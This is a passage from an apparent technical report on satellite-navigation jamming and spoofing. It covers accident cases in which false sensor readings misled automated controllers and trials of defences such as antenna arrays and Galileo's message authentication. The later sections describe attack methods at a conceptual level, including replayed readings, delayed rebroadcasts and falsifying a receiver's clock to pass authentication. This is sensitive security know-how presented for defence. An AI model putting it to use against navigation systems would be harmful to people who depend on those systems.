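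Airlines reported 0.77 events per 1,000 flights, while the flight data showed about 80 signal losses per 1,000, roughly a hundred times as many. Crews probably do not report every brief loss, and not every loss comes from interference. The two programmes also cover different sets of flights, and neither figure measures the number of attacks.

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a longer series from flight data. The rate of signal loss rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then only to 57.1 in 2025, a provisional figure. These rates are lower than Faqir's for an overlapping period, so the two series should not be combined.

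The small rise in 2025 may also leave out an increase in spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can keep reporting a position without recording a loss. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in its flight data. Its airline reports show 193 per cent more spoofing and 67 per cent more jamming in 2025 than in 2023, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

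Interference is far more common in some regions than the worldwide average. In April 2025, it affected 27.4 per cent of flights in the area covered by the six governments, and more than 42 per cent in some places, according to *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025). Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency says the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, confirmed from the countries' monitoring data that the source was in Russia.

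National totals of pilots' reports are much smaller. Sweden's transport agency received 495 reports in 2024 and 733 in 2025 up to 28 August, according to The Map Room's *More on Suspected Russian GPS Interference in the Baltic* (2025). India counted 1,951 cases in the two years after it made reporting compulsory, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. These totals partly reflect how strictly each country requires reports.

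Changing the unit can also distort a trend. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from the air traffic control providers' association CANSO, cites a rise from 300 incidents a day worldwide in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) gives about 1,500 flights a day by August. CANSO's figures include jamming, while EconoTimes' figure covers only spoofed flights, so comparing January's 300 with August's 1,500 would misstate the growth of either.

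### The Gulf in early 2026

Windward counted more affected ships on the first day of the Iran war than Lloyd's List Intelligence counted in the first four days. The companies must have used different definitions, areas or data, but Hunt does not describe their methods. Lloyd's List Intelligence's daily count of events rose from 350 at the start of the war to 672 on 2 March, and a typical event lasted three to four hours.

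Raymaker and colleagues found sustained anomalies in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war. Their study is the best-documented global count of affected ships, but its data end in February 2025, so it gives no comparable figure for the later outbreak. ESA cites a newer global figure from GPSPATRON, an interference-monitoring company, which reported more than 10,000 affected ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first.

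### How one false position spreads through a ship

A ship's satellite receiver supplies many systems besides the chart on the bridge. One of them, the Automatic Identification System (AIS), broadcasts the ship's position, so a false position also reaches other ships. Suppose two ships are 2 kilometres apart and spoofing shifts the reported position of one by 5 kilometres, directly away from the other. The second ship's AIS display then shows the first 7 kilometres away. Its radar still shows the correct 2 kilometres, because radar measures distance by timing the echoes of its own signal.

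The Seto ferry uses both radar and AIS, so its software might register one vessel as two. If it gave AIS priority over radar, it could turn too late. If the same false signal shifted both ships' positions by 5 kilometres in the same direction, the distance between them on AIS would still be correct, but both could be much closer to rocks than their charts showed. Other spoofing makes every affected receiver report the same position. Raymaker and colleagues found dozens of ships in the eastern Mediterranean whose reported positions jumped to an airport in Jordan. A collision-avoidance system relying on AIS alone would place these ships at almost the same position.

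False satellite time can also affect other equipment on a ship. GPS sets ships' clocks and regulates the timing of radar equipment, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*. Radar may therefore not be fully independent of the satellite receiver.

Interference can also affect the systems meant to help after an accident. A Royal Institute of Navigation report, described in Safety4Sea (2026), found that the maritime distress system relies on satellite position and time. The institute is a British professional body. Hunt gives the example of a beacon worn by a sailor who falls overboard. It switches on in the water, calculates its position from satellite signals and transmits it, so in a spoofed area it would probably send rescuers to the wrong place. RNTF's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) notes that some critical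 systems use satellite signals unnecessarily, which exposes them to interference.

### Terrain warnings and clocks in aircraft

An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its position and height with a stored map of the ground. If a false position places the aircraft over a mountain, the system may issue a "pull up" warning when there is no high ground below. If the false position is over the sea but the aircraft is actually near a mountain, the system may give no warning. IATA lists both effects among the possible consequences of interference.

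Faqir reports 15,023 terrain warnings recorded during cruise in the same 21 months. Airliners usually cruise higher than any mountain, so few of these warnings can have been genuine, though the data do not show that interference caused them all. A pilot told Hunt that his navigation map had shifted by up to a mile and that systems had indicated that his aircraft was on a taxiway during take-off.

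A spoofed aircraft may also broadcast its false position to controllers and nearby traffic, and it can lose its collision-avoidance system. Text messaging between pilots and controllers can fail too, because it depends on GPS time. One false signal can therefore make several of these systems fail, which is called a common-cause failure.

The effects can also last long after the aircraft has left the area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 450 kilometres in 30 minutes, so it may have to approach an airport without satellite navigation even if there is no interference nearby.

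### Drones, driverless vehicles, ports and grids

Records for other infrastructure are much poorer. Baltic News' *International Civil Aviation Organization tells Russia to stop GNSS interference* reports that interference around the Baltic has made drones uncontrollable, but omits how many were affected and what happened to them. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports a United Nations researcher's warning that disruption can affect mobile networks, public transport, rescue work and financial systems. RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026) describes risks to land surveying, large construction projects and national timing systems in the Gulf. None of these accounts measures an outage or a wrong action by a driverless vehicle.

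To test for false alarms, Raymaker and colleagues examined 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, where their software typically flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ships. The test did not cover cranes, driverless trucks or other port equipment.

The lack of records does not show that these systems are unaffected. Ships and airliners broadcast their positions publicly, so outsiders can detect many of the errors. Substation clocks and warehouse robots make no such broadcasts, and their operators may be the only people who know when they have received a false time or position.

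### What happened to the affected craft

Most of these series count exposure to interference and do not record whether a ship changed course or an aircraft came near the ground. Windward linked jamming to slower traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, but attacks on ships and the withdrawal of insurance also kept vessels away, so the change in traffic does not measure the effect of false positions. IATA reports that interference has led to some diversions and route changes but does not say how many.

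A survey by the Royal Institute of Navigation comes closer to measuring the outcome. It drew on 300 captains and more than 100 other experts, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. AllMind, summarising the survey secondhand, reports that interference had led 14 per cent of affected crews into unsafe or unlawful situations. Captains who had serious problems may have been more likely to respond, so this is not a reliable rate for shipping as a whole.

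These records are also hard to apply to driverless machines because the ships and aircraft had human crews. A navigator whose chart shows the ship at an airport knows the position is false and can look out of the window. A pilot can switch to ground-based radio beacons or ask air traffic control for directions. A learned controller may have no such check, although software could reject an impossible position more consistently than a tired crew.

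## Accident and attack reports in which false readings led to wrong actions

Accident investigations often show what a machine did after it received a false reading, which records of interference rarely do. The cases below involve conventional automation, except the last two, which involve learned systems in driverless cars.

### The overfilled reservoir at Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk is a power plant in Missouri that stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water spilled over the wall and eroded the bank beneath it, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

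Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, investigated the failure for the federal energy regulator. The level sensors hung deep in the reservoir and measured water pressure, which the control software converted into a level:

level = z + p / (ρg)

Here *z* is the height at which the sensor is supposed to hang, *p* the pressure, ρ the density of water and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If the sensor rises by 1 metre, there is 1 metre less water above it, but the software still uses the old value of *z*, so it reports a level 1 metre too low.

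The sensors rose because the plastic pipes that held them had moved. The plant's owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir in 2004 to stop leaks and did not want bolts to pierce the new lining, so the pipes hung on cables fixed only at the top and bottom. Hendron and colleagues concluded that the flow from the pumps had pushed the pipes out of line. All the sensors had the same weak mounting, so averaging their readings did not remove the error.

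On the morning of the failure, the first pump stopped automatically, and a remote operator stopped the second just below its automatic limit. Both pumps stopped at the right level according to the readings, but the water was actually about 1.2 metres higher, roughly 20 centimetres above the lowest part of the wall.

Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when water touched them. The higher probe was 10 centimetres below the top of the wall beside it. But the wall had settled unevenly, and 33 of its panels were lower than that probe, so water could flow over them without reaching the probe. The original design stopped the pumps if either probe was wet, but a later change required both to be wet for a full minute, so the lower probe could no longer stop the pumps by itself.

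Staff had seen signs of the error 11 weeks earlier, when they found the water within about 10 centimetres of the top of the wall. They removed one sensor that disagreed with the other two and added 12 centimetres to the average of those two. In October they noticed that the pipes had moved, so they lowered the pump limits by 60 centimetres. This left a margin of about 90 centimetres below the lowest part of the wall. That would have been enough for a constant error of that size, but the error was still growing.

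A pressure gauge in the power plant could have exposed the sensor error. The day before the failure, with the pumps off, the gauge indicated a level 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir sensors did. The two had agreed closely the previous winter. During the final filling, the reported level also stayed flat for 12 minutes while two pumps should have raised it by about 60 centimetres. A residual test comparing the reported level with the level expected from the pumps' flow could have detected this discrepancy.

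The flood destroyed a park caretaker's house and injured his family of five, but nobody died, according to Courthouse News. Missouri's utility regulator blamed delayed repairs and recommended that one official oversee safety at all the company's power plants, the Southeast Missourian reported. Hendron and colleagues noted that the reservoir had no spillway. A spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure even with the false readings.

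### The undetected train near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stationary train, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains the cause.

The Metro detects trains with track circuits. In each section of track, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal. When the receiver loses the signal, the control system treats the section as occupied. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a broken wire also cuts off the signal, which stops trains instead of letting them collide.

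The train detection system protected against a missing signal but not a false one. Near Fort Totten, a fault in the transmitter's electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. The receiver accepted it, so the section of track appeared empty even with a train on it. The effect resembled spoofing, although no attacker was involved.

The fault began five days before the crash, after technicians replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power. From then on, the control system failed to detect almost every train that crossed the section. An undetected train receives no speed command, so it brakes, but earlier trains had enough speed to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. The train that was later hit entered at about 40 kilometres an hour because of congestion and stopped inside the faulty section.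 The control system then commanded the train behind it to accelerate to 89 kilometres an hour.

A curve and a fence hid the stationary train from the approaching driver. She applied the emergency brake, but there was too little distance left to stop.

The software that set train speeds used only the current state of each section. If it had also used earlier states, it could have flagged a train that entered a section and never left. The Metro had developed a better test for faulty circuits after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. After the 2009 crash, the NTSB issued nine recommendations on similar train control systems, six of them urgent, according to METRO Magazine (2009). It separately asked the Metro to install automatic alerts for trains that disappear from the system.

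### One sensor and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that lowered the aircraft's nose when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could start again a few seconds later.

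Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's official accident report found that a replacement sensor, fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots on the previous flight had the same problem, but they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. They did not mention this step in their written fault report.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. One angle-of-attack sensor read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15, and the false high reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to push the nose down. The pilots switched off the motor that moved the horizontal tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail enough by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian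 investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

Boeing intended the aircraft to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake disabled the warning on aircraft without an optional display, including the two that crashed.

Regulators worldwide grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The software doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, because the pilots can fly without MCAS. MCAS now also acts only once for each high reading and moves the tail only as far as the pilots can counteract with the control column.

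### Recorded readings at Natanz

The Stuxnet malware attacked the fast-spinning centrifuges that separate uranium isotopes at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The security consultant Ralph Langner analysed its code and found that one version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. The malware first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them during the attack. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed.

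This was a replay attack against both the operators and the plant's automatic protection. The protective software took its readings through the same compromised controller, so it also received the recording. A separately wired pressure gauge with its own shut-off could have shown the true pressure and stopped the process.

The extent of the damage is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, based on international inspectors' records of machines that Iran removed. Iran has not published a full investigation, so there is little public evidence of what its operators saw or what they changed afterwards.

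### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Two shipping-data companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, found false positions in its broadcasts and concluded that interference was the probable cause (Inside GNSS, *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, 2025). The shipping company had not confirmed this. Other ships had reported satellite interference in the Red Sea the day before (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025).

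Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the ship's displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south and disoriented the crew. No one was hurt, but the damage cost millions of dollars and the salvage took more than five weeks.

There is good evidence that the ship broadcast false positions, but weaker evidence that they caused the grounding. The broadcasts do not show what the crew saw on the radar or depth sounder, or what orders they gave. A jump of hundreds of miles is also much easier to recognise as false than the slow drift in the yacht trial, so the crew may have known the position was wrong but lacked a reliable replacement near the shoals.

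The ship's voyage records and the crew's testimony could help settle the question. The ship sails under the Liberian flag, and the Liberian Registry requires owners to report any grounding, according to its *Marine Investigations* page. The registry investigates when doing so may help improve the rules. After the accident, the *ATALANTA WEEKLY REPORT* (2025) from MSCIO, a European naval security centre, advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional navigation without electronics.

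### A pedestrian in Tempe

An earlier accident with a learned system shows that accurate sensors do not guarantee a correct action. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's accident report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it did not correctly predict her path.

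The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving. It later left that braking on while its system drove, and made other changes to its software and its supervision of drivers.

### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's taxis stalled in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars' fallback procedure failed under unusual conditions, and there is no evidence of a broken sensor. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to continue. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

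A Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the power cut, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But by evening the remote workers had more requests than they could answer quickly, and cars stopped in the road to wait.

A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. If remote workers can answer 70 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute, 900 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will wait about 13 minutes for an answer. The actual request rates are not public, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide. More than 1,500 cars in San Francisco stood still for at least two minutes.

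At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Workers retrieved at least 63 cars by hand, although Waymo counted 62. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher waited 53 minutes.

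Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Stopping to ask for help can be sensible for one car at one junction, but it can block a city when hundreds of cars do it at once. The stalled cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some cars may have to move before others can, which is difficult to arrange if the company handles each car separately.

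The power cut that affected the traffic lights also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Remote assistance may need those networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so it is unclear how much the network problems contributed.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, and cars that receive the message can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help. A company director described the change in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of help requests, but it also removes a human check. A false or outdated message could affect every car that receives it.

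KQED also mentions that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The cause is unclear, so the incident can't be counted as either a sensor failure or a fallback failure.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the machine received | What happened | Evidence that could have prompted a safer action | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | A water level about 1.2 metres too low | The pumps overfilled the reservoir | The power plant's pressure gauge | 11 weeks after staff first noticed an error |
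| Fort Totten, 2009 | A signal that the track was empty | A train accelerated towards a stationary one | The train's earlier position | Five days to find the fault, but only seconds for the driver |
| Lion Air, 2018 | An angle about 21 degrees too high | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | The second angle sensor | One earlier flight, then about 11 minutes |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | An angle about 60 degrees too high | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | The second angle sensor | About six minutes |
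| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Recorded normal readings | Valves closed and pressure rose | A separately wired gauge | Unknown |
| MSC Antonia, 2025 | A position hundreds of miles away | The crew ran the ship aground | Radar and depth measurements | Unknown |
| Tempe, 2018 | Accurate readings that the software misclassified | The car did not stop for a pedestrian | The pedestrian's earlier movements | 5.6 seconds |
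| San Francisco, 2025 | Accurate images of dark traffic lights | Cars stopped and waited for help | News of the power cut | Several hours |

In most of these cases, the automatic system did not use useful evidence that was already available. The 737 MAX carried a second angle-of-attack sensor, and Taum Sauk had another pressure gauge. More sensors would not have helped much unless the control software compared their readings and took a safe action when they disagreed.

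Engineers can also set backups using the same mistaken assumption as the main system, even when the backups use different technology. The probes at Taum Sauk worked by electrical contact and did not depend on the pressure sensors. But the engineers set both the operating level and the backup probes without knowing the lowest height of the wall to within 30 centimetres, and probes at the wrong height could not correct that mistake.

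### How people respond to false readings

Frequent false alarms make it hard for operators to recognise an alarm that signals real danger. The Metro's control centre received about 5,000 alarms a week for empty sections that appeared occupied and about 3,000 for occupied sections that appeared empty, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. If controllers did not respond to one of these alarms within a minute, the software deleted it.

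The software also deleted more than 1,000 "ghost trains" from the display each week. These usually came from faulty circuits, but the same procedure could remove a real train that the system no longer detected. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know a collision was coming. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms, so repairing those circuits could have made the remaining alarms much more useful.

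Operators may also have no reason to suspect automation that is behaving as usual. The driver near Fort Totten told her passengers that the train had stopped because of another train ahead, though she could not see one. When her train started again, she would reasonably have assumed that the track was clear. The NTSB cites research showing that people often miss failures in automation that has proved reliable. Drivers on earlier trains had not reported the faulty circuit either. Their trains often slowed to keep a safe distance, so another slowdown did not seem unusual, according to NTSB findings quoted by IEEE Spectrum.

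On the 737 MAX, a single false reading could shake the control column to warn that the wing was about to lose lift, and also set off speed and altitude warnings. In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated these warnings when it tested how pilots responded to unwanted nose-down movements by MCAS, the automatic trim system. The tests therefore gave poor evidence of how quickly pilots would identify the problem in a real emergency.

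Investigators asked Taum Sauk's remote operators whether they had seen anything unusual in the graphs of the water level. All but one said no. The other remembered the reading freezing once or twice and returning to normal after staff reset it, but the reset did not test whether the reading was accurate.

Staff who recognise a problem may also face pressure to keep a plant running. The plant's superintendent told police that he felt pressure from his bosses after he lowered the water level in October 2005, according to the Southeast Missourian. Each extra foot of water was worth money because it could generate electricity.

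Ships' crews can mistake interference for an ordinary equipment fault. In interviews described in the Down To Earth article, many professional mariners had no clear procedure for false positions, and their security training mostly covered deceptive emails and USB drives. Many also said that their ships had no paper charts and that crews rarely practised navigating by the stars, so they could not easily follow the advice to navigate without electronics. The article does not give the number of mariners interviewed, so it can't show how common these problems are.

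### False readings before the accidents

Several of these systems had produced the same false readings before anyone was hurt. The circuit near Fort Totten missed almost every train for five days, and the Lion Air aircraft landed safely with the same faulty sensor. At Taum Sauk, the reported level reached similar heights on many other days in December without a breach.

The false readings led to accidents only when a train stopped within one short section of track or the sensor error grew beyond the reservoir's remaining margin. Pumps also overfilled the Cabin Creek reservoir in Colorado, but its dam held. Hendron and colleagues attribute this largely to the dam's compacted, cleaner rock and gentler slope. A period without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a machine's readings are correct.

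### What carries over to learned controllers

The false water level at Taum Sauk and the false signal on the Metro that the track was empty came from faults in the sensors and their wiring, so any controller, learned or not, would have received them. A learned controller trained on data from failed gauges might have detected that the water level at Taum Sauk stayed flat while the pumps were running.

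Training on recent data could also have hidden the problem. The Taum Sauk readings became erratic in August 2005, four months before the failure. A model retrained on that autumn's data might have treated the erratic readings as normal. Engineers would need to check the sensors independently before training a model on their readings.

The conventional cases show less about how a learned controller would choose its action. Investigators could trace MCAS's movements to a rule that engineers had written, and Boeing could change that rule. In a learned controller, it may be much harder to find out why a false reading produced a particular command, or to show that retraining has corrected the fault in every situation. The San Francisco case also shows a risk for fleets. Cars with the same software can respond to an unusual event in the same way, so a problem that would be small in one car can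 affect many at once and cause a large problem for the city.

Published cases overrepresent failures that caused deaths or expensive damage, because these are investigated in detail, while false readings that a backup catches may never become public. Companies can also withhold information that would help outsiders judge a failure. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had told the state regulator only that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

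The cases therefore can't show how often false readings cause accidents, or whether learned controllers are safer than conventional ones. That comparison would require records of all the false readings each kind of controller received, including those that caused no harm.

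## Trials of defences for navigation and timing

Some defences detect a false satellite position or time, others supply a replacement, and few do both. Receiver makers, space agencies and university groups have tested these defences mostly on conventional hardware and software. A learned controller that takes its position from a protected receiver gets the same protection as a conventional controller, with the same gaps.

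### Checks inside the receiver

A receiver usually tracks many more satellites than the four it needs. The extra measurements let it test residuals, much as a power grid's estimator does. This test can expose one counterfeit signal among genuine ones, but not a full set of counterfeits consistent with the same false position.

Comparing separate satellite systems closes part of this gap. If GPS puts a car 500 metres from where Galileo, the European system, puts it, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Receivers also look for sudden jumps in position or time and for unusual signal strength. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a check that compares signal quality with the total power reaching the antenna. Jamming raises the power and lowers the quality, while strong counterfeit signals can raise the power and keep the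 quality high. The alarm thresholds were set with data from Stanford University and tested at the 2024 Jammertest in Norway, so they could not have been tuned to the test.

The 2025 Jammertest drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). The receiver maker u-blox took part and published its results in *Jamming and spoofing detection performance at Jammertest 2025 in Andøya, Norway* (2025). In one pair of tests, a transmitter imitated satellite signals to simulate a false driving route, first for GPS alone and then for Galileo alone. The false signals started from the true position, with the time correct to within 100 billionths of a second. According to u-blox, its receiver followed the true route until the false signals grew strong, then raised an alarm and stopped reporting a position, while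 competitors' receivers followed the false route.

These are a vendor's claims about a development version of its software. Each test spoofed only one satellite system, so the receiver could compare the false signals with genuine ones from the other. An attacker who spoofed both systems at once would prevent that comparison. The receiver also raised spoofing alarms in some tests that involved only jamming, which u-blox describes as deliberate caution. If a driverless vehicle stopped at every such alarm, an ordinary jammer could halt it.

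The same receiver kept its position while a 50-watt jammer swept through one range of frequencies at a time, because it could switch to satellite signals in the other ranges. It would have no signals to switch to if a jammer covered every frequency at once.

The organisers explain in *Jammertest* (2026) that they don't collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their findings. Published results therefore probably include more successes than failures. The paper distinguishes coherent spoofing, in which the counterfeits continue smoothly from the real signals, from incoherent spoofing, in which the receiver suddenly picks up a different set of satellites. Incoherent spoofing is easier to detect, so readers need to know which kind a test used to interpret its detection rate.

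Learned detectors are at an earlier stage. ESA describes a project in which the Swiss startup onocoy simulated and collected spoofed data to train an AI system to recognise it. The detector may later be installed in onocoy's network of fixed receivers.

### Antennas that sense direction

Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, but a single spoofing transmitter sends all its counterfeits from one place. Two antennas are enough to notice the difference. If they are a distance *d* apart and a signal arrives at an angle θ to the line between them, it travels farther to one antenna than to the other by

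d cos θ

Suppose the antennas are 9.5 centimetres apart, half the wavelength of the main GPS signal. A signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same time, while a signal along the line between them travels an extra 9.5 centimetres to the far one. This extra distance normally varies among the signals from eight genuine satellites. If it is the same for all eight signals, they probably come from one transmitter.

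The same arrangement can cancel a jammer. Waves that arrive along the line between the two antennas are half a wavelength out of step, so adding the two outputs cancels them, while waves from overhead arrive in step and reinforce each other. An adaptive antenna combines several elements and adjusts the combination so that its blind spots follow the sources of interference. It also loses the signals of satellites in those directions. Each extra element allows it to block only about one more transmitter.

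ESA's *Final Presentation “Cybersecure GNSS for Autonomous Mobility”* (2025) reports trials of CECIL, a prototype spoofing detector for vehicles. CECIL compares the direction each signal comes from with the satellite's expected direction. Its developers, Sagax Communications and Pro Environ, drove it through open, suburban and urban areas. They claim it reliably detects spoofing within 5 seconds at up to 250 to 300 metres from the spoofer. In open areas, they report a detection rate above 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. If the false-alarm rate refers to separate checks every 5 seconds, it would allow up to 36 false alarms an hour. The transmitter in the Texas drone trial was 620 metres away, beyond CECIL's stated range, although that range probably depends on the transmitter's power.

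The direction a signal arrives from can also help a receiver keep working during an attack. *Classification of Authentic and Spoofed GNSS Signals Using a Calibrated Antenna Array* (2025) sorts signals into genuine and counterfeit groups by direction, and adds the measured distances when direction alone isn't enough. The receiver can then calculate its position from the genuine signals, provided the attack has not drowned them out.

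Civil aviation first used adaptive antennas on specialised aircraft, such as those that inspect airports' navigation equipment, according to Stanisak and Musmann (2026). Airbus flew one on a test aircraft at the 2025 Jammertest but had not yet analysed the results when it described the flights. Several transmitters in different places can still defeat a check that looks for a single source, and reflections from buildings can make genuine signals seem to come from the wrong direction.

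### How Galileo's data authentication works

Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a cryptographic check to the data in Galileo's free public signal. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the only satellite service of its kind in operation.

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data in blocks of 30 seconds. Galileo's ground system combines the data with a secret key, *K*, to produce a short code called a tag:

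tag = MAC(K, data)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag calculated from the data and a key by a public method. Anyone with the key can make a tag as well as check one, so Galileo keeps the key secret until receivers have stored both the data and the tag. In the usual mode, the data arrive in one 30-second block, the tag in the next and the key in the block after that. The receiver then calculates the tag itself and compares it with the one it stored. It has to check at least 40 bits, so a random guess has about a one in a trillion chance of passing.

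An attacker might try to send a false key that matches false data. To prevent this, the keys form a chain:

K_i = Hash(K_{i+1})

The hash function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Galileo generates the chain of keys from last to first and releases them in the opposite order, so someone who has collected every released key still can't calculate the next one. A receiver can check a new key by hashing it repeatedly until it reaches the root key, which carries a digital signature.

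Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data. The receiver has to know that a tag arrived while its key was still secret, so it needs a clock that doesn't depend on the signals it is checking. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* sets the clock's required accuracy between 30 and 300 seconds, depending on the mode. For receivers with poorer clocks, a slower mode releases the key five and a half minutes after the tag.

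In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy describe testing a prototype for the receiver maker Hexagon. Over 24 hours on a rooftop with a clear view of the sky, the prototype could authenticate the data 99.87 per cent of the time. On a five-hour drive around Calgary, the figure was 97 to 98 per cent in residential, suburban and ordinary urban areas, but less than 79 per cent among tall downtown buildings, which interrupted the signals. These gaps do little harm if the receiver has already checked a set of data, because it can use that set for hours.

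At the 2023 Jammertest, the prototype raised a warning whenever the organisers falsified the navigation data or the tags. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) also reports that receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine messages from altered ones in live trials.

### What authenticated data still let through

OSNMA, Galileo's system for authenticating navigation messages, can't protect against jamming, because a receiver that loses the signal also loses the authentication tags and keys. During jamming of the main Galileo frequency in Norway, the prototype had no navigation messages to authenticate.

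OSNMA authenticates only the message a signal carries, not the arrival time used to calculate distance. If an attacker records a genuine signal and retransmits it slightly late, the measured distance increases but every authentication tag remains correct. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) notes that an attacker can also shift the receiver's position by keeping the genuine message and changing the timing of the signal that carries it. In Norway, Pirsiavash and colleagues found that the prototype reported data from rebroadcast signals as authentic while calculating a false position.

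The clock requirement blocks old recordings. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) explains that a synchronised receiver can detect and reject replayed data. But a clock that may be wrong by 30 seconds can't reveal a delay of a few millionths of a second. A receiver that was already tracking the real signals, or has a precise independent clock, is more likely to notice such a short delay.

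Attackers can also target the receiver's clock. Wang and colleagues tested two commercial receivers and two software-based ones, all with OSNMA. When the researchers falsified a receiver's reference time to match the counterfeit signals, every attack passed authentication and produced a position and time of their choice. The cryptography worked as designed, but the receiver only checked that its reference time agreed with the time in the signals, and both were false. Setting the clock from a protected source prevents this. A plant that takes its reference time from an unprotected network service may get much less protection from OSNMA than it expects.

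### Where authentication stands in 2026

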